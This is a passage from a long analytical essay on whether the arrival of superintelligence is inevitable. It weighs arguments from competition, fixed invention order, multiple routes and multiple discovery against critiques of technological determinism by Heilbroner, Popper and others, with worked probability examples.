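The founders support the second premise with examples of inventors who independently made the same thing and civilisations that developed alike in isolation. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years when they met, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. The founders' recent example is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. The two-year gap is short, but nobody was trying to prevent GPT-4, so we can learn from it how fast people build what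 they want, but little about what happens when they try to hold back.

The founders use the third premise to deal with apparent counterexamples. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. The founders concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

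This makes their view narrower and easier to test than the stream comparison suggests. A single technology with unique, quick and overwhelming advantages that humanity gave up for good would refute it. But people mostly learn the size of a technology's advantages by using it. If everyone abandoned a technology early, its advantages would remain speculative, and a defender of the third premise could say they were never overwhelming. The test therefore tends to exclude the most successful cases of restraint.

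To support the fourth premise, the founders compare two ways to clean rooms. A vacuum cleaner makes a worker faster, but every room still needs a worker, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. They infer that companies will have to automate fully or struggle, and that any country that refuses AI will fall far behind. This is the competition argument again, and it depends on the same two conditions. Erdil agreed with Patel that one willing jurisdiction would be enough to start explosive economic growth. Patel then asked what would happen if the United States embargoed that country. Besiroglu thought an embargo was plausible once the power of AI was obvious, but added that other countries would have a reason to copy the one that was growing. An embargo would lower the payoff from building alone, which is one of the two numbers the argument depends on.

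Kevin Kelly, who had charted predictions of the Singularity in 2007, made a longer case for a fixed order of invention in his book *What Technology Wants*. In the chapter *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) argued:

1. In every period, most inventions and discoveries have come from more than one person independently.
2. In ancient times, separate continents developed technologies in a similar order.
3. In modern times, sequences of improvement have been difficult to stop or divert.

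Therefore, if history ran again, the same general inventions would appear in roughly the same order.

Kelly admitted that nobody could prove this without rerunning history. For the second premise, he used the archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 prehistoric innovations that had arisen independently in three regions of the world. People in a fourth region, the Americas, had also made 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations had appeared in each region. The correlation was 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of the similarity is unsurprising, since people had to master blades before they could make axes. But Kelly also found regularities with no obvious cause, such as rock art always coming before sewing.

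The correlations are impressive, but they can't show that inventions were inevitable. Troeng's list contains only innovations that arose in all three regions, so it leaves out those that arose in only one. A shared order also doesn't determine dates, because two regions can follow the same sequence thousands of years apart.

Kelly claims only that the general form of an invention is inevitable. He thought the electric light bulb was inevitable but Edison's particular bulb was not. In his example from the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently found a formula needed for a nuclear bomb. Only two used it in experiments, and only one built a bomb during the war. The Soviet Union and France built theirs later. The example supports Kelly over two decades, but which team built the bomb and when would have mattered a great deal to anyone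 living through the war.

What counts as the general form of AI therefore matters. The founders of Mechanize call the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them "a false choice". Kelly might have treated that choice as a detail people can control. In The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, he wrote that people may be unable to avoid assembly lines but can design them to favour either output or workers' skills.

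In the same post, Kelly distinguished two senses of "inevitable". A technology is inevitable in the weak sense if someone will build it at least once, and in the strong sense if it will come into general use whatever billions of people want. AT&T's Picturephone, which Kelly saw at the 1964 World's Fair, met only the weak standard at the time because it worked but had only about 500 subscribers at its peak. Kelly considered the weak sense trivial because some tinkerer will eventually build almost anything.

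Building a single superintelligence might be enough to change everything, but a tinkerer can't yet build one. Borretti notes that companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward. While that remains true, a builder needs investors, customers and a government that permits the work, so even one superintelligence requires a good deal of public consent. If costs fall far enough, that requirement will disappear.

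Kelly's general view didn't commit him to superintelligence. Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI would come soon, including that intelligence can expand without limit, and wrote that there was no evidence for them at that time.

### Many routes

Sceptics often pick out one difficult step and conclude that the whole technology will fail. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Technology Forecasting*, thinks this is usually a mistake, because people can go around the step. A critic of the Wright brothers could have said correctly that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, and still have been wrong about human flight. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing material for a bomb at once, and only one had to work. Applied to superintelligence, the argument is:

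1. There are several routes to superintelligence, and any one of them would be enough.
2. Each has a reasonable chance of working.
3. The routes face different obstacles, so one can work even if the others fail.

Therefore at least one will probably work.

Suppose there are five independent routes to superintelligence, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one works is about 83%, even though each route will probably fail.

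The conclusion depends heavily on the third premise. Suppose instead that all five routes need the same thing, such as much cheaper computing power. In the table, each route's overall chance stays at 30%, and only the proportion of the risk that is shared changes.

| Chance that the shared requirement is met | Chance that each route then works | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|
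| 100% | 30% | 83% |
| 75% | 40% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

In the last row, five routes are no better than one. Vinge, who gave the variety of routes as a reason for confidence, noted that three of his four depended on better computer hardware. Gwern also accepts that the argument fails if a law of physics rules out the goal, or if every version of a technology requires the same very difficult step.

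People's choices can be a shared obstacle too. A treaty that limited large computing clusters would block every route that needs them, however different they were otherwise. Gwern argues against people who think a technology is too difficult. To conclude that superintelligence will come whatever anyone chooses, someone would also have to show that no policy can close every route.

Vinge offered some support for this view. He thought people might reach superhuman intelligence by gradually improving how they work with computers, and that developers often made such improvements without recognising them as steps towards it. A government would struggle to ban something that looks like better office software. Borretti thinks the routes in use are much less varied, because the same researchers move between a few companies, which adopted the same methods at about the same time. He asks how something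 inevitable could be so centralised. But centralisation doesn't rule out inevitability, since companies may all have chosen one method as the best available and could turn to others if a government banned it. As long as the leading method needs enormous data centres, though, a few governments could block it, and the remaining routes might take much longer.

### With a date and without one

None of the three arguments contains a date. Vinge took his date from the growth of computing power, a method that Ray Kurzweil later turned into a general law. Amodei said in his essay that AI "more capable than everyone" might be only one or two years away, but his claim about the transistor gives no reason to expect it that soon.

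The founders of Mechanize agree that full automation is coming but disagree about when. Erdil and Barnett publicly debated their dates in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025). Erdil told Patel that AI able to do everything a remote worker does might arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu's date was about five years, or 20%, sooner. Besiroglu said he would revise his view considerably if AI could finish an unfamiliar new video game, or if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion. That evidence would bear only on the date. The essay's main claim would be unaffected even if AI that could do all remote work arrived in 2030, fifteen years before Erdil's date.

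The philosopher David Chalmers made a more cautious argument for eventual arrival in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that human-level AI will come "before long", by which he meant within centuries. AI smarter than any human will follow "soon after", meaning within decades, and superintelligence soon after that. He qualified every step with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, a lack of desire to create them, or active prevention. On this view, people could still choose to prevent superintelligence, for example by banning it.

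Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), tried to close off active prevention. In 2025 he told Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can act for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
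4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first reason is true today, but it is not enough to support Sutton's conclusion. If only a few countries can build superintelligence, an agreement among them might prevent it without a world government.

The next table lists what would count as evidence against each view. Vinge, Chalmers and the founders of Mechanize more or less named this evidence themselves. The entries for Amodei and Sutton follow from their premises.

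| Who | Date | Evidence against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | Computer hardware stops improving while still far short of the brain, or someone shows that machines cannot think |
| Amodei | Possibly by early 2028 | Against the date: no such AI by then. Against inevitability: a way to enforce a halt on authoritarian states |
| Barnett and colleagues | None in the essay | Humanity permanently gives up a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages |
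| Sutton | None | The countries able to build superintelligence agree to stop, and keep to the agreement |
| Chalmers | Within centuries | Someone shows that no machine can do what the brain does. A successful ban would not count |

If governments paused AI for ten years, the founders of Mechanize could say they had always expected delays, and Sutton could say the agreement would eventually break down. Borretti would fix such undated claims by attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable". Calling superintelligence "10-inevitable" means claiming that nothing people do could keep it from arriving within ten years. A ten-year pause would refute that claim, and the three arguments above give it little support, because competition, a fixed order of discovery and a choice of routes are all compatible with a long delay.

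## The view that arrival depends on what people choose

People who reject inevitability claims can accept that rivals compete and that inventions build on one another. They deny that these pressures determine what people will build and when, regardless of what anyone decides. Historians and philosophers debated this question, usually as one about technological determinism, long before anyone applied it to superintelligence.

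### The dispute over determinism

Determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and that it shapes the society around it. A person can accept one of these ideas without the other. The economist Robert Heilbroner examined both in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), starting from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists.

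Heilbroner thought that technology follows a fixed sequence. He pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time and rarely leap ahead. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He thought many scientists could say roughly what technology would be capable of in 25 or even 50 years, though they couldn't draw up a timetable of discoveries. People can build only what they understand and what their industries are able to make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, knew how a steam engine should work but had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder.

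Heilbroner limited his claim about the sequence of technological development to societies that want to develop productive technology, and he thought the direction of progress depended partly on what a society rewards. For example, the French introduced interchangeable parts first and the English did so independently, but the system did not catch on in either country because their governments took no interest and the market did not reward it. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

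Heilbroner also explained that technology can seem like an impersonal force in a market economy because the spread of inventions depends largely on market forces. He called determinism a problem of one historical period, in which people had unleashed technical change but had only rudimentary means of guiding it. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

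The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, asked why scientists so often feel they have no choice. He discussed Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission. In the physicist Werner Heisenberg's view of Hahn's case, if one scientist holds back, someone else will make the discovery. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1947 that he and his colleagues could not suppress their new science of cybernetics, because that would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. Winner attributed this momentum to the work of thousands of people, supported by widely shared beliefs, and he did not think the outcomes were inevitable "in any absolute sense".

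Hahn probably couldn't have prevented the discovery of fission by abstaining, but everyone able to discover it, acting together, could have. Competition makes it hard to get everyone to abstain, and so does the technical appeal of the work, which an agreement between rivals would not remove. J. Robert Oppenheimer told a hearing in 1954 that people could argue against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, when the design made little technical sense, but that the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

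MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) reported that historians and sociologists of technology by then considered the idea of inevitability "laughable". Its example was the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor rather than gas because the electricity industry influenced consumers decades earlier. This is weak evidence against inevitability, since either kind of refrigerator keeps food cold. Kevin Kelly claimed only that the general form of an invention is inevitable, which is consistent with the example.

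Interchangeable parts are a better case, because a whole method of production had to wait for the right conditions. Whether the steam engine that Hero built in ancient Alexandria is an even better case depends on why people who had a working model treated it as a toy. Winner thought such inventions had little use in a society that kept science apart from practical work. Heilbroner stressed that a useful engine needed metalworking and machine tools that did not yet exist. If Heilbroner was right, more enthusiasm for steam would have made little difference for a long time.

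Critics of determinism have good evidence that choices affect the form, use and timing of inventions, but less evidence that choices decide whether an invention ever arrives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises determinists for neglecting institutions and interests, but concedes that the physical and energy limits they emphasise will almost certainly constrain future AI.

### Popper's argument against predicting history

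The philosopher Karl Popper had a larger target than technology. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957, he attacked the belief that history follows laws towards a necessary end. He called this belief historicism. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes his 1957 preface, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
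2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper defended that step by saying that people can't anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow, because they would then already know it. He admitted that this was not a proof, but later published what he regarded as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, it concludes that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

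Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the informal defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, then nobody knows it yet, but it doesn't follow that there is any. The article compares the defence to a teacher's argument that a class will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers they don't know. Popper could reply that people have always learned things nobody expected. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but it comes from experience rather than logic.

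A second weakness is that people can foresee an achievement without knowing how to bring it about. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television although they had no idea how to build a set. Someone about to multiply two ten-digit numbers on a calculator can also predict that they will know the product in a minute, without yet knowing what it is.

Popper acknowledged that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. How far it applies to superintelligence therefore depends on how much people still have to discover. The argument has little force if larger versions of existing systems would be enough, and much more if superintelligence requires an idea that nobody has had.

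Even then, a forecaster can give a probability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that known methods are enough, in which case superintelligence is 90% likely within ten years. Otherwise it needs a new discovery, which arrives at a rate of 3% a year and so has a 26% chance of coming within ten years. The overall chance is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 64%.

The forecaster needs to know nothing about the missing discovery except roughly how often such discoveries happen. That rate may be little more than a guess, which justifies giving a wide range of dates but not refusing to give any dates.

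In Partisan Review (1959), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse objected to the first step of Popper's argument. He argued that scientific knowledge changes history only when it meets a society's needs and capabilities, and that observers can base predictions on the tendencies they see in those needs. Vinge's claim about competition is a prediction of this kind, since he expected governments to use whatever gave them an advantage. But Marcuse's reply helps more in predicting what people will do with a discovery than when they will make it.

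According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper also thought that historical trends, unlike scientific laws, always depend on conditions and may disappear when those conditions change. He thought science mostly makes predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict eclipses without an "if" only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and no society is like that. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is conditional because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows things down much, an assumption that people leave out when they call the same event inevitable.

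Still, Popper's conclusion is about prediction, and an event can be unpredictable without depending on choice. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but it almost certainly will eventually, and ordinarily people's decisions don't affect it. If superintelligence were like that, Popper would be right that nobody could name the date, and the people who call it inevitable would be right too. His argument therefore counts most against forecasts that confidently give a date. To show that arrival depends on choice, his followers need a separate argument about what people can prevent.

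### The same dispute about AI

Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, think the disagreement about AI is largely about history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists call the change inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, call it likely. Bostrom made it conditional on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Fisher and Severini count Vinge as a strong transformationalist, although in 1993 he allowed that the Singularity might never happen.

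They argue that technical expertise can't settle the matter, because everyone in the debate must answer three questions that science can't:

- Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could people recognise it?
- How far back should forecasters look for patterns, and how far ahead can they project them?
- Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold progress back, keep level with them or fall behind?

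The forecaster Theodore Modis supplied much of the data behind Ray Kurzweil's account of accelerating progress, but the two interpret it differently. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while Modis sees the middle of an S-shaped curve that will flatten out.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument because they need favourable answers to all three questions. If each answer is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three are right is 73%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, someone would have to be about 99.7% sure of each answer. This is a good objection to certainty but, as they acknowledge, a weaker one to the claim that the conclusion is probably true.

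The burden is also lighter than they suggest. A machine that can do nearly every job will transform society whether or not philosophers agree that it is intelligent. A few more years of progress in one field could be enough to produce such a machine, without centuries of exponential progress across all technology. The third question has also become partly measurable. Lifland and colleagues' estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research provide evidence on whether innovations are outpacing bottlenecks in the field that matters most.

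One reply to the founders of Mechanize is that influence is very unevenly distributed, so a small group or a single person can change the course of history. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. During the Cuban Missile Crisis another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. If either man had decided otherwise, there might have been a nuclear war.

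These cases show that individuals can matter enormously, but both men were deciding whether to use a weapon that others had already built. The cases are relevant to superintelligence only because a nuclear war might have prevented or delayed its arrival. If Yudkowsky was right in 2000 that such a war would probably set humanity back ten to fifty years, even Petrov may have changed only the date when superintelligence arrives.

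How much one group affects the date depends on how easily others can replace it. Suppose ten independent teams are trying to build something, and each has a 5% annual rate of success. The average wait is two years, and if one team gives up, it rises to only 2.2. Now suppose the combined rate is the same but one team accounts for half of it. If that team gives up, the average wait doubles to four years. The reply to Mechanize is therefore most convincing for fields in which a few people do most of the work.

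The same reply holds that the Scientific Revolution grew out of unusual cultural conditions in Europe and could easily not have happened. If so, the founders of Mechanize are wrong to compare the whole history of technology to a stream running downhill. But the point would bear less on the prospects for AI in 2026 than in 1500, because many countries now have scientists, computers and reasons to compete.

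Borretti thinks people reach the wrong conclusion partly because "inevitable" covers the whole future. He grants that almost anything may happen over a million years, and that humans may no longer be the dominant intelligence by then. But he argues that this doesn't mean anyone should build superintelligence now, and compares that inference to reasoning that since everyone dies some day, one might as well die today.

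He also disputes the claim that superintelligence is too valuable to pass up. He argues that humans probably wouldn't receive the benefits, and that modern societies already use regulation to block many valuable things, including housing. Others see superintelligence as humanity's destiny. He replies that people could extend the same historical trends to incompatible futures, such as one in which humans upload their minds.

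The second answer is sound. The first shows that governments can restrict something valuable, but not that they will restrict AI. Borretti thinks AI companies have little political power to resist. Amodei says American policymakers have rejected chip controls because of the money at stake, which suggests that Borretti is too optimistic.

### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

If investors believe a technology is coming, they have a reason to fund it. Suppose this belief brings in enough money and talent to raise its annual rate of arrival from 3% to 6%. The chance that it arrives within ten years then rises from 26% to 45%, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether it can work.

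The belief can also change how rivals treat each other. In the earlier game with a 20% risk of disaster, each state did best by holding back if it thought the other was at least 44% likely to do the same. If both put that chance at 60%, both hold back. But if a widely repeated claim that superintelligence is inevitable lowers their estimates to 30%, both build, confirming their pessimism, even though the machine is no more useful and no less dangerous than before. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. In the version of the game without a risk of disaster, however, the belief makes no difference, because each state builds regardless of what it expects the other to do.

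Opponents may also give up. MIT Technology Review worried in 1998 that people who ought to help decide how to use technology would see no point in fighting the inevitable. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper on information retrieval research, complains that people who accept the industry's story only try to moderate or delay the harm. Borretti makes the same complaint about AI safety researchers. He argues that those who are certain superintelligence is coming will look for a way to make it safe and, even if there is none, won't notice that they could try to stop it.

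*Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, from the newsletter The Convivial Society, finds it odd that people supposedly convinced AI is inevitable use so much wealth and power to impose it. Its examples include Ohio State University, which made the use of AI mandatory, and Purdue, which made competence with AI a condition of graduating. These institutions are spreading a technology that already exists, so the examples are weak evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence. Someone can also, without contradiction, believe that a technology is certain to come and spend money to make it come sooner or to own it when it does. Clemmensen took a similar position in 1999, when he called the Singularity inevitable but not its timing.

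None of this makes the strict claim true, that a technology will arrive whatever anyone chooses. If a technology arrives because people believed it would, their prediction was correct, but its arrival still depended on what they believed and did.

Belief in a forecast can also make it false. If enough people were alarmed by an early date for superintelligence and slowed its development, superintelligence would arrive later than forecast. Fisher and Severini do not estimate how strongly belief in AGI speeds its development, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

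### Who is speaking

Critics often point out that people who call AI inevitable stand to gain from saying so. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits notes that AI companies make money from adoption and so have an obvious interest in seeming inevitable. In 1998, MIT Technology Review made a similar point about futurists who earned lecture fees and book contracts by claiming to know what was coming.

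The reply is that a speaker's motive affects how much anyone should learn from hearing a claim, but doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an AI executive would call superintelligence inevitable if it were, and a 90% chance if it weren't. A listener who thought inevitability 50% likely should raise that to just over 51% after hearing the executive's claim. The executive's word is very weak evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it, and the listener still has to examine the executive's reasons. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states would carry on without the democracies would be equally strong if a critic of the industry had made it.

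### What the view has to concede

People can control when superintelligence arrives even if its eventual arrival is nearly certain. Arrival would remain nearly certain even under restraint much stricter than the halved rate considered earlier. If lasting controls cut the annual chance of arrival from 3% to 0.3%, the chance of arrival within 50 years would be only 14%, but the chance within a thousand years would still be 95%.

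Denying eventual arrival as well therefore takes more than an argument that restraint is effective. The controls would have to keep tightening so that the rate falls towards zero, or something would have to put the technology permanently out of reach. Heilbroner's evidence that societies steer invention is no reason to expect either, though Popper's argument cannot rule them out.

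## Whether independent discovery shows that an invention had to happen

When two people independently make the same invention, it did not depend on either one alone. Kelly and the founders of Mechanize go further and treat such cases as evidence that inventions arrive once their preconditions exist. Sociologists have argued for a century about whether that follows, partly because there is no agreement on how often independent discovery happens.

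### The lists

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published 148 cases of the same invention or discovery by two or more people. They thought an invention was inevitable once its preconditions were in place and did not depend on any one inventor, though nobody could know of it in advance, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

Ogburn and Thomas took their cases from histories of science and technology, and mostly followed the historians on what counted as the same discovery. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 differed too much from William Harvey's in 1616. But they credited the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later and could have read Archimedes. They listed nine claimants for the telescope, with dates from 1558 to 1609.

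By 1961, Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, had collected 264 cases of independent discovery, which he called "multiples". He called discoveries with only one discoverer "singletons". Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, included cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery made years before. He thought singletons were the exceptions that needed explaining, because he believed all discoveries are "in principle multiples", a remark quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. One of his reasons was that the chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished and other people made them again. Another, as the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, was that scientists worry about being first and behave as if someone else is about to get there. Merton concluded that most singletons would have been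 multiples if the first discovery had not stopped other scientists from completing theirs.

Cavendish is good evidence because he didn't publish his discoveries, which left others free to make them independently. The general claim is harder to test, because if we assume that every discovery made by only one person would have been made by others had they not been interrupted, no list of discoveries could count against it.

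### Counting what nobody discovered

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate what the lists leave out. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Several hands close on some apples, and none on others. If each man's choice is independent, the number of hands per apple follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The chance that exactly k people make a given discovery is then

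e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!,

where m is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery and k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The share of possible discoveries that nobody makes is e^(−m), and the ratio of double to single discoveries is m/2.

If m = 1, 37% of the possible discoveries are never made. For people to make 99% of them, m has to be about 4.6. Doubles would then outnumber singles by 2.3 to 1, and fewer than 5% of the discoveries made would have a single discoverer. So if Price's picture is right and nearly everything discoverable gets discovered, singles should be rare.

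Price compared the case of m = 1 with Merton's collection:

| Number of discoverers | Expected from 1,000 possible discoveries, m = 1 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not collected |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The match is close for two, three and four discoverers, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later fitted the same kind of curve to other collections. This undercuts the usual argument, because chance alone can produce as many double and triple discoveries as Merton found even when more than a third of the possible discoveries are never made.

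The Poisson distribution fits the bottom of the table badly, though. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same problem in four sets of cases: Merton's, 1,434 that Simonton had gathered over a decade, 880 from a database of protein structures, and a set they drew from citation records. In each, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than a Poisson distribution would produce.

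The likely reason is that some discoveries attract far more people than others. In the protein database, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries have m = 3 and the other half have m = 0.2. The average is 1.6, which would leave 20% unmade if all discoveries were alike. Instead, people miss 5% of the popular half and 82% of the unpopular half, or 43% overall. A long tail of discoveries with many discoverers is therefore compatible with a great deal that nobody finds. (Some of the tail may also come from historians, who look harder for rival claimants to famous inventions.)

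Merton's list contains no singletons, or discoveries made only once, so it can't show how common they are. The writer Brian Potter estimated their share among important inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and searched for independent attempts at each. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Under Price's model, that implies an m of about 0.9, with 41% of possible inventions unmade. Also counting serious failures and workable descriptions raises the number of cases to 105, which implies an m of about 1.4 and an unmade share of 24%. By either count, singletons are far more common than the 5% expected if nearly all possible inventions had been made.

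Ordinary research has even fewer multiples. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, concludes from several studies that about 2–3% of scientific papers report something that others found at about the same time. For US patents, disputes over who invented first suggest a figure of only 0.02%. The best study covers protein structures, where nearly every result goes into one database, and it found that 2.9% had multiple discoverers. Price's model would then imply that 94% of possible structures will never be found, which is hard to believe, and the error is mainly in the model.

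### What publication hides

Unlike the men in Price's analogy, who keep reaching for apples whatever the others do, real researchers usually stop when somebody else publishes. In a 1966 survey that Clancy describes, 63% of 1,947 scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and many in that position never finish the work.

Suppose that independent attempts at some discovery succeed at a combined rate of 10% a year, and that everyone still working gives up a year after the first publication. A second discoverer then appears in only about 10% of cases. Someone applying Price's model to that record would infer an m of about 0.2 and conclude that 82% of such discoveries never happen. But at 10% a year, more than 99% of them happen within 50 years. A record in which most discoveries have only one discoverer therefore can't refute Merton, since it may only mean that other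 researchers heard about the first discovery quickly and stopped.

Hidden multiples may be especially common in technology. INSEAD Knowledge notes that several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery, but the rules for inventions don't allow this, so the second inventor leaves less evidence.

Clancy partly avoids this problem by treating the chance of being beaten as an annual rate. If a scientist drops a project, and the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. Clancy thinks the rate could be closer to 10% for ideas whose importance is foreseeable, which would cut the 20-year figure to 12%. He concludes that the main body of knowledge would survive such losses but many minor ideas might not, and that the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Superintelligence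 is not one of these, and is unlikely to be missed through inattention, because companies are already spending heavily to reach it.

If an idea has a 2.5% chance of being found each year, the chance that it is still missing falls to 8% after a century. The chance also falls with time in *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), which treats proofs of a theorem as arrivals that accumulate from the day someone first conjectures it. There m is a rate multiplied by time rather than a fixed number, so many of the discoveries that Price's model counts as never made may just be late. This assumes that people keep looking. If a field loses interest in a question, the rate can fall towards zero and the answer may never be found.

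Wars provide a partial test, because they separate researchers without stopping their work. During the First World War, citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics became less similar each year. During the longer separation of the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before a Soviet mathematician introduced him to a body of work on such problems. So a large and very able research community can miss something discoverable for decades. But Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics did not obviously transform the quality of American work, perhaps because the two sides had found the most important ideas separately.

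### What counts as the same invention

In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device much like the transistor, which Bell Labs built two decades later. He probably never made one, and almost certainly couldn't have with the materials of the time. Potter counts this as a multiple because Lilienfeld described a mechanism that could have worked. That is reasonable when asking whether the idea would have occurred to someone else, but the patent is weak evidence that someone else would have produced a working transistor.

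Independence is just as hard to judge. Potter excluded Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber because Hancock had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Li and colleagues use a looser test, treating papers as versions of one discovery if they replaced the same earlier work in later citations. For example, they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the structure of DNA in 1953. But James Watson and Francis Crick had seen Franklin's data before they published, so the two papers were hardly independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) goes further and includes several papers by the same authors that together make up one breakthrough. This may be useful for studying citations, but it doesn't help us judge whether anyone else would have made the discovery.

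People disagree about how common multiples are, probably in part because they define them differently. The law professor Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that, according to surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost every one was invented by independent teams at nearly the same time. Even under Potter's broadest definition, the share is only 55%.

### Inventions that never appear on a list

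Every list of inventions leaves out the things that nobody invented, and better research can't add them. In Price's example, m = 1 and people make 632 of 1,000 possible discoveries. If we add another 1,000 that are so obscure that m is only 0.001, people make one of these on average. The historical record grows from 632 discoveries to 633, which no historian would notice, while the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes rises from 37% to 68%.

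Potter's timeline includes only inventions with a "profound, global, and enduring" effect. He points out that it contains some whose importance people recognised late, such as electrical induction, and that the overall rate of multiples is still high. He calls this weak evidence that people miss few such ideas. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because an idea that people never recognised could not appear on the timeline.

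The gap matters less for any technology that people are already trying to build. But it undermines the general argument that whatever can be invented will be, because inventions are usually made by several people independently.

### The telephone and the Difference Engine

Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray's filing reached the same office. Potter finds it hard to say whether Gray had made a serious attempt to build a telephone or had only described one. Even so, if Bell had fallen ill that winter, someone else would very probably have produced a telephone within a few years. Both men had come to the idea while trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, and they were replaceable because the telegraph industry wanted a way to do this.

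Charles Babbage had no such industry to support him. In the late 1840s he designed his second Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator that would compute and print mathematical tables. In 1991 the Science Museum in London finished a working version of the calculating section, keeping to tolerances that workshops of Babbage's time could have achieved. The parts could therefore have been made about 140 years earlier, though for a century many people had assumed that Victorian engineers could not have built the machine. Georg Scheutz, a Swedish printer, and his son Edvard read about Babbage's earlier design and had a simpler machine of the same type running by 1853, but they found hardly any buyers.

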